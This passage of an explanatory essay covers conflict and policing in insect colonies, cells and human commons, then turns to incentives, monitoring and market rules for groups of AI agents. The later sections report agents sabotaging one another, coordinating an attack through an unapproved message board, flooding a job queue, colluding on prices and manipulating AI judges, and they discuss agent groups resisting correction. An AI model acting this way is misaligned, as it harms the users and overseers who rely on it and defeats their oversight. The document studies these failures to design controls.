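Part of the dispute is about definitions. Boomsma dates the transition from the point when workers become permanently committed to their role, while Bourke treats it as a longer process that includes what came before and after. But whether early workers could mate with outsiders is a factual question, and the answer would show how much conflict there was to overcome. So far, Bourke seems to make a stronger case that colonies could have had such conflicts than that the conflicts shaped the colonies' origin.

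*Eusociality through conflict dissolution* (González-Forero and Peña, 2021) proposes that colonies began with a conflict that later disappeared. Suppose a daughter could raise two offspring by leaving or help her mother raise 1.5 more by staying. The daughter is equally related to her own offspring and her mother's, so she does better by leaving. Her mother does better if the daughter stays, because 1.5 offspring with a relatedness of 0.5 are worth more to her than two grandoffspring with a relatedness of 0.25. The mother may therefore make her daughter stay, for example through chemical signals.

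The daughter's descendants might evolve resistance to the signals. But if helpers take over dangerous or tiring work, mothers may also evolve to lay more eggs. Once a helper adds more than two siblings, staying is better for her too, and selection no longer favours resistance. This result comes from a mathematical model and holds only if helpers make it easier for the mother to produce more young. It shows that a colony without conflict over helping could have started with it.

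### How can one disagreement damage other traits?

Boomsma also argues that conflict within a colony affects how it divides its resources but not how it gathers them, so the colony still works as a unit. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, an organism or colony is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Two parties each have an ideal point, and each controls some of the mutations. A mutation spreads if it brings the colony closer to the ideal of the party that controls the mutation.

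Suppose the queen and the workers disagree about how much food male larvae should get but agree about how far foragers should travel. On an arbitrary scale, the queen's ideal for the food is 4 and the workers' is 0, while the ideal travel distance for both is 0. The colony starts at the queen's ideal. A mutation controlled by the workers then changes the food from 4 to 1 and the travel distance from 0 to 2. The colony's overall distance from the workers' ideal falls from 4 to √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, so the mutation spreads even though it makes foraging worse for both sides. A later mutation controlled by the queen can push the food back up and disturb foraging again.

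When two parties with equal power conflict over two or more traits, the outcome is, on average, farther from each party's ideal than the two ideals are from each other. Both would do better if either gave in completely. But selection does not favour giving in, because it would tend to make a party worse off at the next mutation.

In Rautiala and Gardner's model, conflict can keep foraging from reaching its best value because one mutation can change several traits. If each mutation changes only one trait, foraging reaches that value and only the food supply keeps shifting. Rautiala and Gardner therefore suggest that this separation between traits helped major transitions happen. Their model has only two parties, so it shows what conflict can do but not how much damage it has done in real colonies. Bourke gives a more direct example of conflict affecting how a colony gathers resources. When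 larvae that could have become workers develop into queens, the colony has fewer workers.

### Whose interest is the group's interest?

In a body grown from one cell, the group's interest is to pass on as many copies of the shared genome as possible through eggs and sperm. A liver cell leaves no descendants of its own, but the eggs and sperm carry the same genes.

Biologists measure an individual's interest by its inclusive fitness, which counts its effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. According to Bourke, inclusive fitness can be defined for the queen and for the workers but not for the colony as a whole, so a colony has no single interest in this sense. A trait can still be said to serve the colony's interest when it serves the interests of the queen and all the workers. Better foraging usually does, because it lets the queen produce more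 offspring, who carry many of the workers' genes.

When the members of a colony have different interests, selection will not necessarily lead them to raise as many young as possible, even if we define that as the colony's interest. West and colleagues expect selection to favour what is best for the group only when there is no conflict between its members.

In many ants, bees and wasps, workers cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son, while the queen's is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a worker's son. Each therefore gains if the colony raises her sons instead of the other's. If the colony raises the same number of males either way, it does equally well whoever their mothers are. But workers that lay eggs may do less of the colony's other work, which reduces the number of young it can raise.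 In some species, workers limit this loss by policing one another.

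## How do natural collectives stop members from cheating?

Natural collectives limit cheating mainly by preventing cheats from benefiting. Their members destroy a cheat's offspring, cut off its food or drive it away. Biologists call an animal or cell a cheat if it gains by making its partners worse off, whether or not it is capable of intent.

In the classic example, honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, but in colonies with a queen, other workers eat nearly all of these eggs, so only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

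### Why do honeybee workers eat each other's eggs?

Whether a worker gains by removing another worker's egg depends on how many males the queen has mated with. Suppose k males have fathered equal numbers of workers. Any two workers have a relatedness of 1/4 through their mother. They also have the same father with probability 1/k, which adds 1/2, so their average relatedness is 1/4 + 1/(2k). A worker's son carries half her genes, so another worker's relatedness to him is half of this:

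1/8 + 1/(4k)

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is always 1/4. If some males father more workers than others, k is the queen's effective number of mates, which is lower than the actual number.

| Queen's effective number of mates | Worker's relatedness to her own sons | To other workers' sons | To the queen's sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

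When a queen mates with more than two males, her workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons, so a worker gains genetically if the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which makes a worker's relatedness 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.15 on average to other workers' sons. If she eats ten eggs laid by other workers and the colony raises ten more of the queen's sons in their place, she gains 10 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 1, as much as from two sons of her own. She would gain even more if the colony raised ten of her own sons, so each worker benefits both from laying eggs and from stopping others from laying.

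In *Male Production*, Ratnieks describes a 1989 experiment in which he and Kirk Visscher moved eggs laid by queens and by workers into the cells where colonies raise males. All 15 colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs, many of which were gone within an hour.

Policing workers sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake. In earlier experiments, they killed about half of the queen-laid eggs that researchers had moved with forceps. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) studied undisturbed eggs and found that over two days, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs from cells for males. The queen replaced 85% of these within three days, so only about 1.4% of the cells lost an egg without getting a new one.

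The whole colony shares this small burden, and the workers themselves detect and remove worker-laid eggs. A queen could not inspect every egg in a colony of up to 50,000 workers. In small colonies, such as those of bumblebees, control is more centralized, and the queen often kills the workers' eggs herself.

### Does policing discourage workers from laying?

Policing also makes laying eggs less worthwhile, so natural selection favours workers that don't try. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay if nobody policed them. In their model, e workers only lay eggs, while w workers do the colony's work. A worker that switches to laying replaces about 1/e of the colony's males with her own sons, but lowers the colony's output by about 1/w.

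In a large colony where workers produce nearly all the males, her gain is (1 − R)/e and her loss is 2R/w, where R is the average relatedness among workers. (Her own son counts as 1 here instead of 0.5, because a male leaves more descendants when his worker daughters also have sons.) Selection stops favouring extra layers when the gain equals the loss, which happens when the share of workers that lay is:

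e / (e + w) = (1 − R) / (1 + R)

Relatedness among honeybee workers (R) is about 0.3, so about 54% of workers should lay eggs. In a species whose queens mate once, R is 0.75 and the predicted share is 14%.

Honeybee colonies that have lost their queen come fairly close to this prediction. Their workers stop policing and raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. About 40% of the workers in these colonies lay eggs, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in colonies with a queen.

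*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers reproduced in species with more effective policing. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, a worker's egg was 41% less likely to survive than a queen's, and 32% of workers had active ovaries. In the honeybee, a worker's egg was 98% less likely to survive, and only 0.07% of workers did.

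In a comparison of ten social insect species, fewer workers laid eggs in species with higher relatedness in colonies without a queen, where nobody polices. Hamilton's rule predicts this. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in those species, perhaps because close relatives have less reason to police one another. The sample is small, and a comparison cannot prove that policing caused the restraint, but relatedness alone would not easily explain the reversal.

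### Relatedness or efficiency?

Workers may also police each other because those that lay eggs do less of the colony's other work. Their eggs may also leave the colony with more male larvae than it can raise. In some ant species, workers attack a nestmate that lays eggs, which can make her ovaries shrink and may force her to work harder.

Policing that makes a colony more productive can benefit workers even if the queen has mated only once. Suppose that in such a colony it replaces 20 sons of other workers (relatedness 0.375) with 20 sons of the queen (relatedness 0.25). A worker then loses 20 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 2.5. But if policing also lets the colony raise four more young queens, who are her full sisters (relatedness 0.75), she gains 4 × 0.75 = 3, for a net gain of 0.5.

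In the mathematical model of *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), policing can evolve in species with singly mated queens if it raises the colony's efficiency very slightly, but may not evolve even where queens mate many times if it lowers efficiency very slightly. For honeybees, though, Visscher thought that egg-laying by workers probably harmed the colony too little to explain why so few of them reproduce.

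If relatedness is the main reason for policing, workers' sons should be common where queens mate once and rare where they mate many times. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, using genetic markers to measure the share of males that were workers' sons. They found no significant link with relatedness, and the trend was the opposite of the one predicted. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of these they produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that the share varied between species probably mainly because of differences in how much harm worker reproduction does.

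Wenseleers and Ratnieks reached a different result in a second 2006 paper, summarised by Ratnieks, which compared 109 species. Workers policed in all 7 species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 where they were not. In the 90 species with data on the mothers of males, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males in the 15 where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in the other 75. Both differences remained after they allowed for shared ancestry among the species.

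The two comparisons give conflicting results on whether relatedness has a measurable effect. The later one is more convincing on this point because it covers more species and includes direct evidence of policing. Hammond and Keller had only seven species in which relatedness favoured policing, so they could have missed a small effect.

But both comparisons show that queens produce most of the males in most species. Relatedness can help explain why workers' sons are a hundred times rarer in some species than in others, but not why they make up only 14% of males in species where relatedness favours them. Part of the reason may be that queens police the workers in about nine in ten of the species where relatedness gives workers no reason to police each other. Hammond and Keller doubt that queens can suppress much worker reproduction except in very small colonies, and give more weight to the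 harm it does to the colony.

Foster and Ratnieks (2001) proposed another explanation, that workers police because of a conflict over the sex ratio. A worker whose mother mated once has a relatedness of 0.75 to her sisters, so she may gain by removing male eggs if the colony then raises more females.

Evidence from individual species is mixed. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police only in colonies whose queen has mated more than once, as the relatedness explanation predicts. European hornet workers police even though their queens usually mate once. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* describes the opposite exception, a colony whose queen had an effective mate number of 3.5 but whose workers produced 12 of its 18 males. Only two colonies in that study had any males, so this one may be unusual even for its species.

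In the Florida carpenter ant, policing of workers' eggs increases as the colony grows, although relatedness stays the same. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, gave workers' eggs to colonies of different sizes. After a day, a median of 90% of the eggs remained in colonies of 60 to 80 workers, but none remained in colonies of more than 1,000.

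Moore and Liebig suggest that workers in a small colony do not need policing, because they would lose more by diverting effort from the colony's growth than they could gain by laying eggs. The workers may also be unable to tell the queen's eggs from other workers' eggs. An established queen's eggs carry chemicals that distinguish them, but a young queen's eggs mostly lack these chemicals. A worker that policed in a young colony would therefore risk eating the queen's eggs.

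### Preventing cheating and evading control

Honeybee workers stop most female larvae from becoming queens, although each larva would gain by becoming one. Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that about half of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could control their own development. Only about one in 10,000 does, because adult workers give the others too little food to become queens.

*Melipona* bees raise queens and workers in identical closed cells, so the adults cannot control which females become queens. Up to 20% do, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill the surplus. By then, the colony has already fed females that will never work for it. Honeybees avoid most of this waste by intervening before the extra queens develop.

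Members can also evolve ways around these controls. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because they chemically resemble a queen's eggs. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that polices them.

In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae develop into dwarf queens in the small cells meant for workers. Dwarfs make up 86% of the queens but head only 22% of the colonies, so evading the worker role this way only sometimes succeeds.

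### Sanctions between species

An insect that polices its relatives can benefit through the genes they share, but a partner from another species usually has to benefit directly from policing. Soybeans and other legumes feed bacteria that live in nodules on their roots. In return, the bacteria fix nitrogen, converting it from the air into a form the plant can use. This takes energy, so a strain that fixed no nitrogen could multiply faster than the rest, as with bacteria inside a host cell.

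Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans penalise bacteria that fix no nitrogen. They stopped a normally cooperative strain from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air around the roots with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen. In one version, they did this to only half of each plant's roots. Bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. Since all the bacteria belonged to one strain, genetic differences between strains could not explain the result.

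The measurements suggested that the plants had cut the oxygen supply to the unproductive nodules, though the researchers described this only as a possible mechanism. If the plant can respond to how much nitrogen each nodule supplies, it does not have to recognise a cheating strain. Control is centralised, since one plant sanctions many bacteria. The sanction may do the plant little harm, because it saves resources that would have gone to an unproductive nodule. But if a nodule contains both productive and unproductive bacteria, cutting its supply harms both.

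No central controller oversees the cleaner fish that eat parasites off reef fish, their clients. A cleaner can cheat by eating its client's mucus or flesh instead. Clients avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to other cleaners, or chase the cheater. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that cleaners behave more cooperatively after a chase. The client that gives chase makes the effort, but other clients may benefit too.

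### Why does cancer occur among nearly identical cells?

The cells of a body have almost no genetic reason to compete, but they mutate as they divide. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster can spread through the body even if it eventually kills both the body and the tumour, because selection among cells favours those that multiply now, regardless of what happens later.

*Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) describes several mechanisms that normally stop cells from cheating. Controls inside each cell limit when it can divide, and others remove cells that have divided abnormally. Signals from the surrounding tissue also keep a cell in the place that supports it. The cell and its neighbours therefore share the work of detection, while the body has to replace the cells it destroys. These mechanisms work so well that cancer occurs less than once per lifetime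 on average, although a body has trillions of cells that could start it.

Even several controls can fail together. Suppose a body has ten trillion cells and three controls on growth, each of which fails independently in one cell in a million. We would expect all three to fail in 10¹³ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 0.00001 cells, so cancer would almost never occur.

But suppose the failure of one control lets a cell multiply into a million descendants. On average, one of them will also lose a second control. If that cell produces a million descendants too, one of them will probably lose the third. The numbers are invented, but they show why a series of controls protects less if each failure creates more cells in which the next control can fail.

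Natural selection also has limited power to improve the controls. It strongly favours controls that work early in life, because a body that dies of cancer before it reproduces leaves no descendants, but it has much less effect on those that matter only after most reproduction is over. According to Bertolaso and Dieli, large, long-lived species seem to have evolved additional controls.

They also argue that mutations only partly explain cancer. A cell with a cancer-related mutation may fail to multiply because other controls hold it back or because the surrounding tissue is healthy. A tumour cell may spread without any new mutation, by reactivating a programme that embryos use to move cells. High relatedness removes a reason for cells to compete, but they still have to coordinate. If this argument is right, even genetically identical cells can stop cooperating when the signals between them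 fail.

### How do people protect a shared resource?

Members of human groups are usually not closely related, so these groups depend more on rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation systems. Each user gains by taking more, but everyone loses if the resource runs out. Some communities had kept the resource from running out for centuries without selling it or handing it to the state.

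Ostrom identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow. These arrangements clearly limited who could use the resource, and their rules suited local conditions and linked what people took to what they contributed. Most users could help change the rules. Monitors were users or answered to them, and penalties started small but increased for serious or repeated offences. People could settle disputes locally and cheaply, and the government accepted their right to organise. In larger systems, small groups managed local matters within larger organisations.

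Farmers who take turns using an irrigation canal can monitor each other with almost no extra effort, because they detect cheating while protecting their own water. The next farmer waits nearby and sees whether the current one runs over time, and the current farmer can stop the next from starting early. Where this is not enough, a community can share the cost of a guard.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies and found good support for the principles, but proposed splitting three of them into more precise parts. For example, they separated limits on who may use a resource from the boundaries of the resource itself.

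Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, examined 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. Rules that suited local conditions, and a fair match between contributions and benefits, were important in all three. Clear limits on who could use the resource mattered more for mobile resources such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation water. These studies compare existing communities, so cooperation may partly be a cause of these practices as well as a result, because a community that already cooperates well will find it easier to hold meetings and enforce rules.

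### Who pays for punishment?

Someone who confronts a cheat takes on the effort and risk, while the whole group benefits, so each member may prefer to leave it to others. Yet in economic experiments, people often pay to punish selfish players, and groups cooperate more when punishment is possible. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think people do this because the later benefits of punishment outweigh the short-term loss when people deal with each other repeatedly.

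Modern states spread the cost of policing among taxpayers and give the job to a central police force. In *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Kümmerli (2011) asked whether the theory developed for insects also fits this arrangement. He compared Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police under the same national criminal code.

He used an index of similarity among residents in place of relatedness. The index was higher in cantons with fewer people and a smaller share of foreign citizens. He measured cheating by recorded crimes per person and policing by police spending per person. Appenzell Innerrhoden, a canton of fewer than 16,000 people, recorded about 27 crimes per 1,000 residents and spent about 240 francs per resident on its police. The city canton of Basel-Stadt recorded about 109 crimes per 1,000 residents and spent about 770 francs per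 resident.

Across all the cantons, those with higher similarity spent less on police, and they had less crime once Kümmerli controlled for that spending. Both results match the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the index partly separates small rural cantons from cities, which differ in many other ways. Cities also attract visitors, who can commit crimes or become victims without counting as residents.

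The theory also predicts that more policing reduces cheating. Cantons that spent more on police had more crime, probably because high crime leads governments to spend more. Kümmerli therefore looked at changes between 2005 and 2007. In 16 cantons that increased police spending, recorded crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 residents. In six that reduced spending, it rose by 1.8 per 1,000, though an increase that small could be due to chance.

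Comparing changes over time is better than comparing cantons in a single year, because it removes constant differences between them. But other things may have changed in those two years, and Kümmerli warns that his correlations cannot establish causes. He suggests laboratory experiments in which researchers vary how similar participants are and measure how much the participants cooperate and police one another.

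## Which incentives and rules could keep a group of AI agents manageable?

Members of a group may hold back if they share the credit for a joint result. Suppose five agents divide their output equally. An agent that makes an extra effort gives up 1 and adds 3 to the output, so the effort is worthwhile for the group. But the agent receives only a fifth of the 3, or 0.6, so it loses 0.4. If all five made the effort, each would gain 15/5 − 1 = 2, but none gains anything if they all hold back.

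The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982. In his model, when only the total output is visible, no way of dividing all of it gives every member a reason to put in the right amount of effort. Someone outside the group can help by refusing to pay when the total falls short. If she pays each of five agents 3 when the output reaches 15 and nothing otherwise, an agent that holds back saves 1 but loses 3. However, a single mistake then costs all five their pay, and an agent that expects another to fail has no reason to try.

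The problem mostly disappears if the overseer can see what each agent contributed. She can then pay an agent 1.5 for each extra effort, which leaves the agent 0.5 better off. She doesn't have to check every time. Under equal shares, an agent gains 0.4 by holding back, so if she checks one time in ten, a penalty of more than 4 will deter it.

Traces make such checks easier than with human employees, but a record of what an agent did does not measure what it contributed. If the fraud agent finds nothing wrong with a roof claim, it may have searched thoroughly or barely looked.

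In training, a developer can give every agent the full reward for the group's output, because a training reward is only a number and doesn't have to be split the way a company splits money among its staff. Each agent then gains 3 from its effort and loses 1. But its reward also depends on what the others do. If each of the other four adds either 3 or 0 at random, their total has a standard deviation of 3, as large as the agent's own contribution. In a group of 100 the standard deviation is about 15, so an agent needs far more training to learn whether its own effort helped. Measuring individual contributions speeds up this learning, though agents may learn to exaggerate theirs.

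A company may need to adjust the size of a team of AI agents more often than the agents' rewards. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, modelled a company that chooses both, assuming that doubling an agent's effort quadruples the cost to that agent. Ray proved that the best team size depends on conditions such as uncertainty and the cost of resources, but the best reward for each agent does not. So if a job becomes less predictable, the company should change the number of agents but not their rewards.

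Ray then added an AI supervisor that measures the workers' output. The supervisor measures more accurately when it spends more resources, but it is also self-interested, so the company has to reward it for measuring carefully. Incentives can therefore fail for the supervisor as well as the workers.

He also found that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. This can happen when a team's value is its supervisor's skill multiplied by its workers' skill. Suppose there are two supervisors, one with skill 3 and one with skill 1, and two groups of workers with the same skill levels. Pairing the better supervisor with the better workers gives a total value of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, while pairing the better supervisor with the worse workers gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. If real teams work this way, it is a mistake for a company to save money by using a cheap model to check an expensive one.

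These results are theoretical. Ray assumes that agents respond to rewards and penalties, as agents do in reinforcement learning. A language model following written instructions may work equally hard regardless of its promised share of the output.

### What carries over from bodies and colonies?

Natural collectives also change what their members gain by cooperating. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) is about how AI could keep producing new ideas, but it describes several ways a collective controls its members. Cells in a body build a surrounding material that organises support and competition among them, which suppresses harmful mutations and removes damaged cells. A developing mammal produces more cells than it needs, and those that form the right connections are more likely to survive.

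An overseer can shape an agent's surroundings by choosing what the agent can read, which tools it has and whose messages reach it. This does not require the agent to care about rewards.

Keeping the agents simple also helps. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that "simpler units are more easily controlled", and point out that members of natural collectives tend to become simpler over time. Specialised insect castes, for example, have smaller brains. An insurer could likewise run its document agent on a small model that can do little else. But simple members make the collective less flexible and may also limit what it can invent. Human societies avoid much of this loss by using reputation, punishment and pay to direct people who remain capable of many things. Human institutions may therefore be a better guide than insect colonies for managing agents built on general models.

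Natural selection can favour a cell that works for its relatives in the same body, but sharing weights does not connect two instances of a model in a comparable way. If a pricing agent fails, the weights it shares with a fraud agent are unaffected, and neither agent has a reason to value the other's success unless training or instructions supply one. Instances of the same Claude model sabotaged one another when their instructions conflicted.

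Tomašev and colleagues suggest that using copies of one model may reduce misalignment within a group. The sabotage does not contradict this, because similar habits can help copies coordinate but do not resolve conflicting instructions.

Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability do not deter AI agents. If the insurer shuts down a fraud-detection agent that approved forged invoices, its replacement may have the same weights and instructions, and no memory of what happened. The threat of a penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if training or instructions make the penalty matter. They sometimes do, as when Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down cartels in the vending games to avoid punishment.

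Some sanctions work without deterring anyone. When a honeybee worker eats another worker's egg, it removes the egg even if the layer could not have foreseen this. Similarly, the insurer can cancel a wrongful payment or revoke the agent's access to the payment system. It can also penalize another agent's owner, who, unlike the agent, has money to lose and can replace or retrain the agent.

A group can police itself well without serving its overseer. Sellers that immediately punish anyone who undercuts them police each other effectively, but their customers pay higher prices. Ostrom's communities had a strong reason to enforce their rules because they were protecting a resource they used themselves. Agents that write and enforce their own rules may have no such reason to protect a principal or a customer, so the overseer has to decide what counts as cheating, and the monitors have to answer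 to her.

Agents may not even protect a resource that they all need. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared resources such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although they could have sustained it. Current models may do better than those in this 2024 study, but the incentive remains, because an organisation that tells its agents to take less gives an advantage to competitors that don't. Whoever controls the resource therefore has to set limits, for example through quotas or prices.

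### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose running agents in a virtual market that is partly closed off from the outside world, with four layers of protection: the market's design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They did not test the layers, and they write that many of the measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice".

The first layer, market design, is meant to keep agents from gaining by harmful behaviour and to stop trouble from spreading. Agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before these affected anything outside. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to its legal owner, and its registered role would determine which tools and records it could use. The market would record every transaction in a log that nobody could secretly change.

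Fees would make agents pay for harm they do to others. One proposed fee applies to adding entries to a database that many agents search. An agent would pay a high fee for adding text 95% identical to existing entries, because such text makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. It would pay little for adding new, verifiable information.

A small fee on every message or request could prevent flooding. In Anthropic's queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests in one run to get 117 jobs accepted. At a tenth of a cent per request, those requests would have cost $2,400, or about $20 per accepted job, while an agent that made one request per job would have paid a tenth of a cent for each. But the fee changes behaviour only if the agents have to stay within a budget or their owners monitor their spending.

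A market could also require agents to deposit a bond before they take on important work, and keep the bond if it catches them cheating. Suppose an agent's owner can gain $500 by cheating on a job, and the market detects one cheat in five. The bond then has to exceed $2,500 to make cheating unprofitable. If the market also wrongly punishes 1% of honest jobs, a $2,500 bond costs honest owners an average of $25 per job. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI judges to decide whether complex work meets the terms of a contract, but acknowledge that agents may try to manipulate these judges.

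If something goes wrong suddenly, automatic circuit breakers would raise fees, slow down particular agents or pause the whole market. Stock exchanges already use them, but a breaker triggered by a sudden rise in activity could interrupt agents that are responding usefully to an emergency.

The main drawback of market design is that isolation makes agents less useful. A claims agent that cannot pay anyone is safe but cannot finish its job, and every channel that lets it act outside the market could also let a dangerous capability out. People cannot check everything that passes through those channels if the volume is too high. The other rules depend heavily on this isolation, because fees and bonds apply only to what agents do inside the market. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a message board that nobody had approved.

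### Checking the agents and watching the group

The second layer sets minimum standards that each agent must meet before entering the market. The agent must resist manipulation, run in its own restricted environment, keep records that people can audit and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping it must also stop any work it has handed to other agents, and there must be a safe way to resume after a false alarm. Agents would retake the tests as the tests improved.

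These standards should keep out agents that are unreliable or easy to take over. But safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose business to a faster, less careful one. Tomašev and colleagues want buyers to pay more for certified agents, which requires buyers to trust the certificates.

This layer has the most evidence behind it because researchers have studied most of these safeguards in single agents, but the evidence is weaker for groups. Tomašev and colleagues expect that training methods designed for interactions with people will need to change for interactions between agents. Certifying each member individually would have missed the problem in the consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied.

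The third layer, monitoring, is meant to catch what the first two miss. Software would watch for signs such as a few agents taking over computing resources. Several independent bodies of trained people would have the authority to investigate and intervene. They would need protection from agents that try to deceive them or overload them with information. Testers would attack whole groups of agents as well as individual ones.

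After an incident, investigators would use standardised logs of prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment to work out what caused it. This can be expensive. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators spent roughly $300 in computing credits on each transcript.

### Law and insurance

The fourth layer puts outside authority behind the other three. It is meant to make someone responsible when no single agent caused the harm. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole instead of finding the one employee at fault. The comparison works well for an insurer's five claims agents, but less well when the insurer's agent, a builder's agent and a homeowner's agent cause harm together, because those three do not belong to one firm.

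Insurance could give companies a financial incentive to use AI agents safely. An insurer might charge more for agents in risky roles and refuse to cover agents without adequate controls. But insurers need records of past losses to set premiums. Reid and colleagues report that the main public databases include harm only once it has become public, and that companies mostly don't disclose the failures they discover internally. Early premiums would therefore involve a lot of guesswork.

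Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that licensed auditors and insurers could compete to certify agents. Competition might lower the cost, but auditors could also attract customers by being lenient, so a public authority would still have to check them. Limits on how much computing power or influence one group of agents can accumulate would make the group less likely to become able to resist correction. International agreements would make it harder to move such a group to a country with weaker rules.

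The more power these institutions have, the more damage their misuse can do. A company, a government or the agents themselves might gain control of the central registry and use it to disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Spreading control among several bodies reduces this risk but makes it harder to respond quickly.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the four layers together would be robust if they mostly failed for different reasons. But several layers depend on the same identity system, so if one owner can secretly register a hundred agents under different names, reputation, limits on market power and legal liability all become less reliable.

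### Who can apply which controls?

Most of these proposals need someone who can set rules for all the agents, and often nobody can. Reid and colleagues describe possible controls for each of their three tiers of governance and identify who could apply them. They do not prescribe any, because the right choice depends on how much harm a failure could do.

| Control | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | Open internet |
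|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable identity | The organisation links every instance to a named owner | A shared system links each agent to its principal | Only agents whose owners volunteer, because no issuer covers everyone |
| Limits on delegated authority | The organisation limits what each agent can pass on | Each organisation limits its own agents, and the platform can require confirmation of a deal | Each organisation limits its own agents |
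| Shared records | The organisation logs the whole chain of actions | Members sign their own records, and a shared log joins them | Organisations can share incident reports voluntarily |
| Reputation | Little need, since the organisation knows its agents | The platform can track conduct | No existing system meets the basic requirements |
| Stopping agents | The organisation can stop all of them | Owners stop their own agents, and the platform can suspend agents or pause activity | Owners can stop agents they still control, but nobody can stop all of them |

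Within one organisation, agents need identities that distinguish even two instances of the same model. If all five claims agents use one account, the log shows that "the claims system" approved a payment but not which agent did. According to Reid and colleagues, the technology for this already exists, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires a record of the full chain of actions.

Limits on authority matter because agents tend to trust requests from other agents. A document agent that cannot make payments might ask the payment agent, which might assume that someone had approved the payment, to make one. To prevent this, the organisation can give each agent only the authority its task needs and check that authority again before every important action. It also needs to limit the agents' combined authority. If an orchestrator may spend $10,000 and allows each of 50 subagents to spend $1,000,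 no subagent exceeds the orchestrator's limit, but together they can spend $50,000.

A time limit is a backup in case an order to stop the orchestrator does not reach its subagents. A subagent with permission to run for one hour will stop within the hour, even if nobody knows it exists.

The organisation can also limit how much work it gives its human reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each person. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation would slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. If a claims manager can properly review 15 payments an hour, the sixteenth waits. This slows the work, so a company may be tempted to raise the limit instead.

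When several organisations share a platform, each can control its own agents but needs the others' help to find out what happened between its agents and theirs. Each organisation can sign its part of the record with a cryptographic key. The signature prevents the organisation from later denying that it supplied that part, but does not prove that the contents are true. The organisations also have to agree on what words mean. One company's agent might use "deadline" for the day goods leave the warehouse and another's for the day they arrive. Reid and colleagues note that OWASP, a software security organisation, includes such differences in its 2026 guidance on agents because an attacker could exploit them.

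Some controls work only if the shared rules make them compulsory. Sellers whose agents fix prices earn more, so they have little reason to look for collusion in their own logs. A marketplace can require sellers to share those logs, watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. It can also impose a waiting period before a deal becomes final, which gives a buyer time to cancel a purchase her agent had no authority to make, but sellers cannot rely on a sale until the period ends.

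Reputation can help members decide whom to deal with, but an agent can build a good record in order to exploit it. For example, it might complete twenty $100 jobs honestly and then disappear with the payment for a $50,000 one. A platform can reduce this risk by limiting the size of an agent's jobs according to its record, and by tying the record to the owner so the agent cannot return under a new name.

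Some of the necessary systems are already in use. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks involved can see that an agent made the purchase, which helps them trace a disputed payment, but they cannot tell from this whether the agent understood what the cardholder wanted.

### Where nobody is in charge

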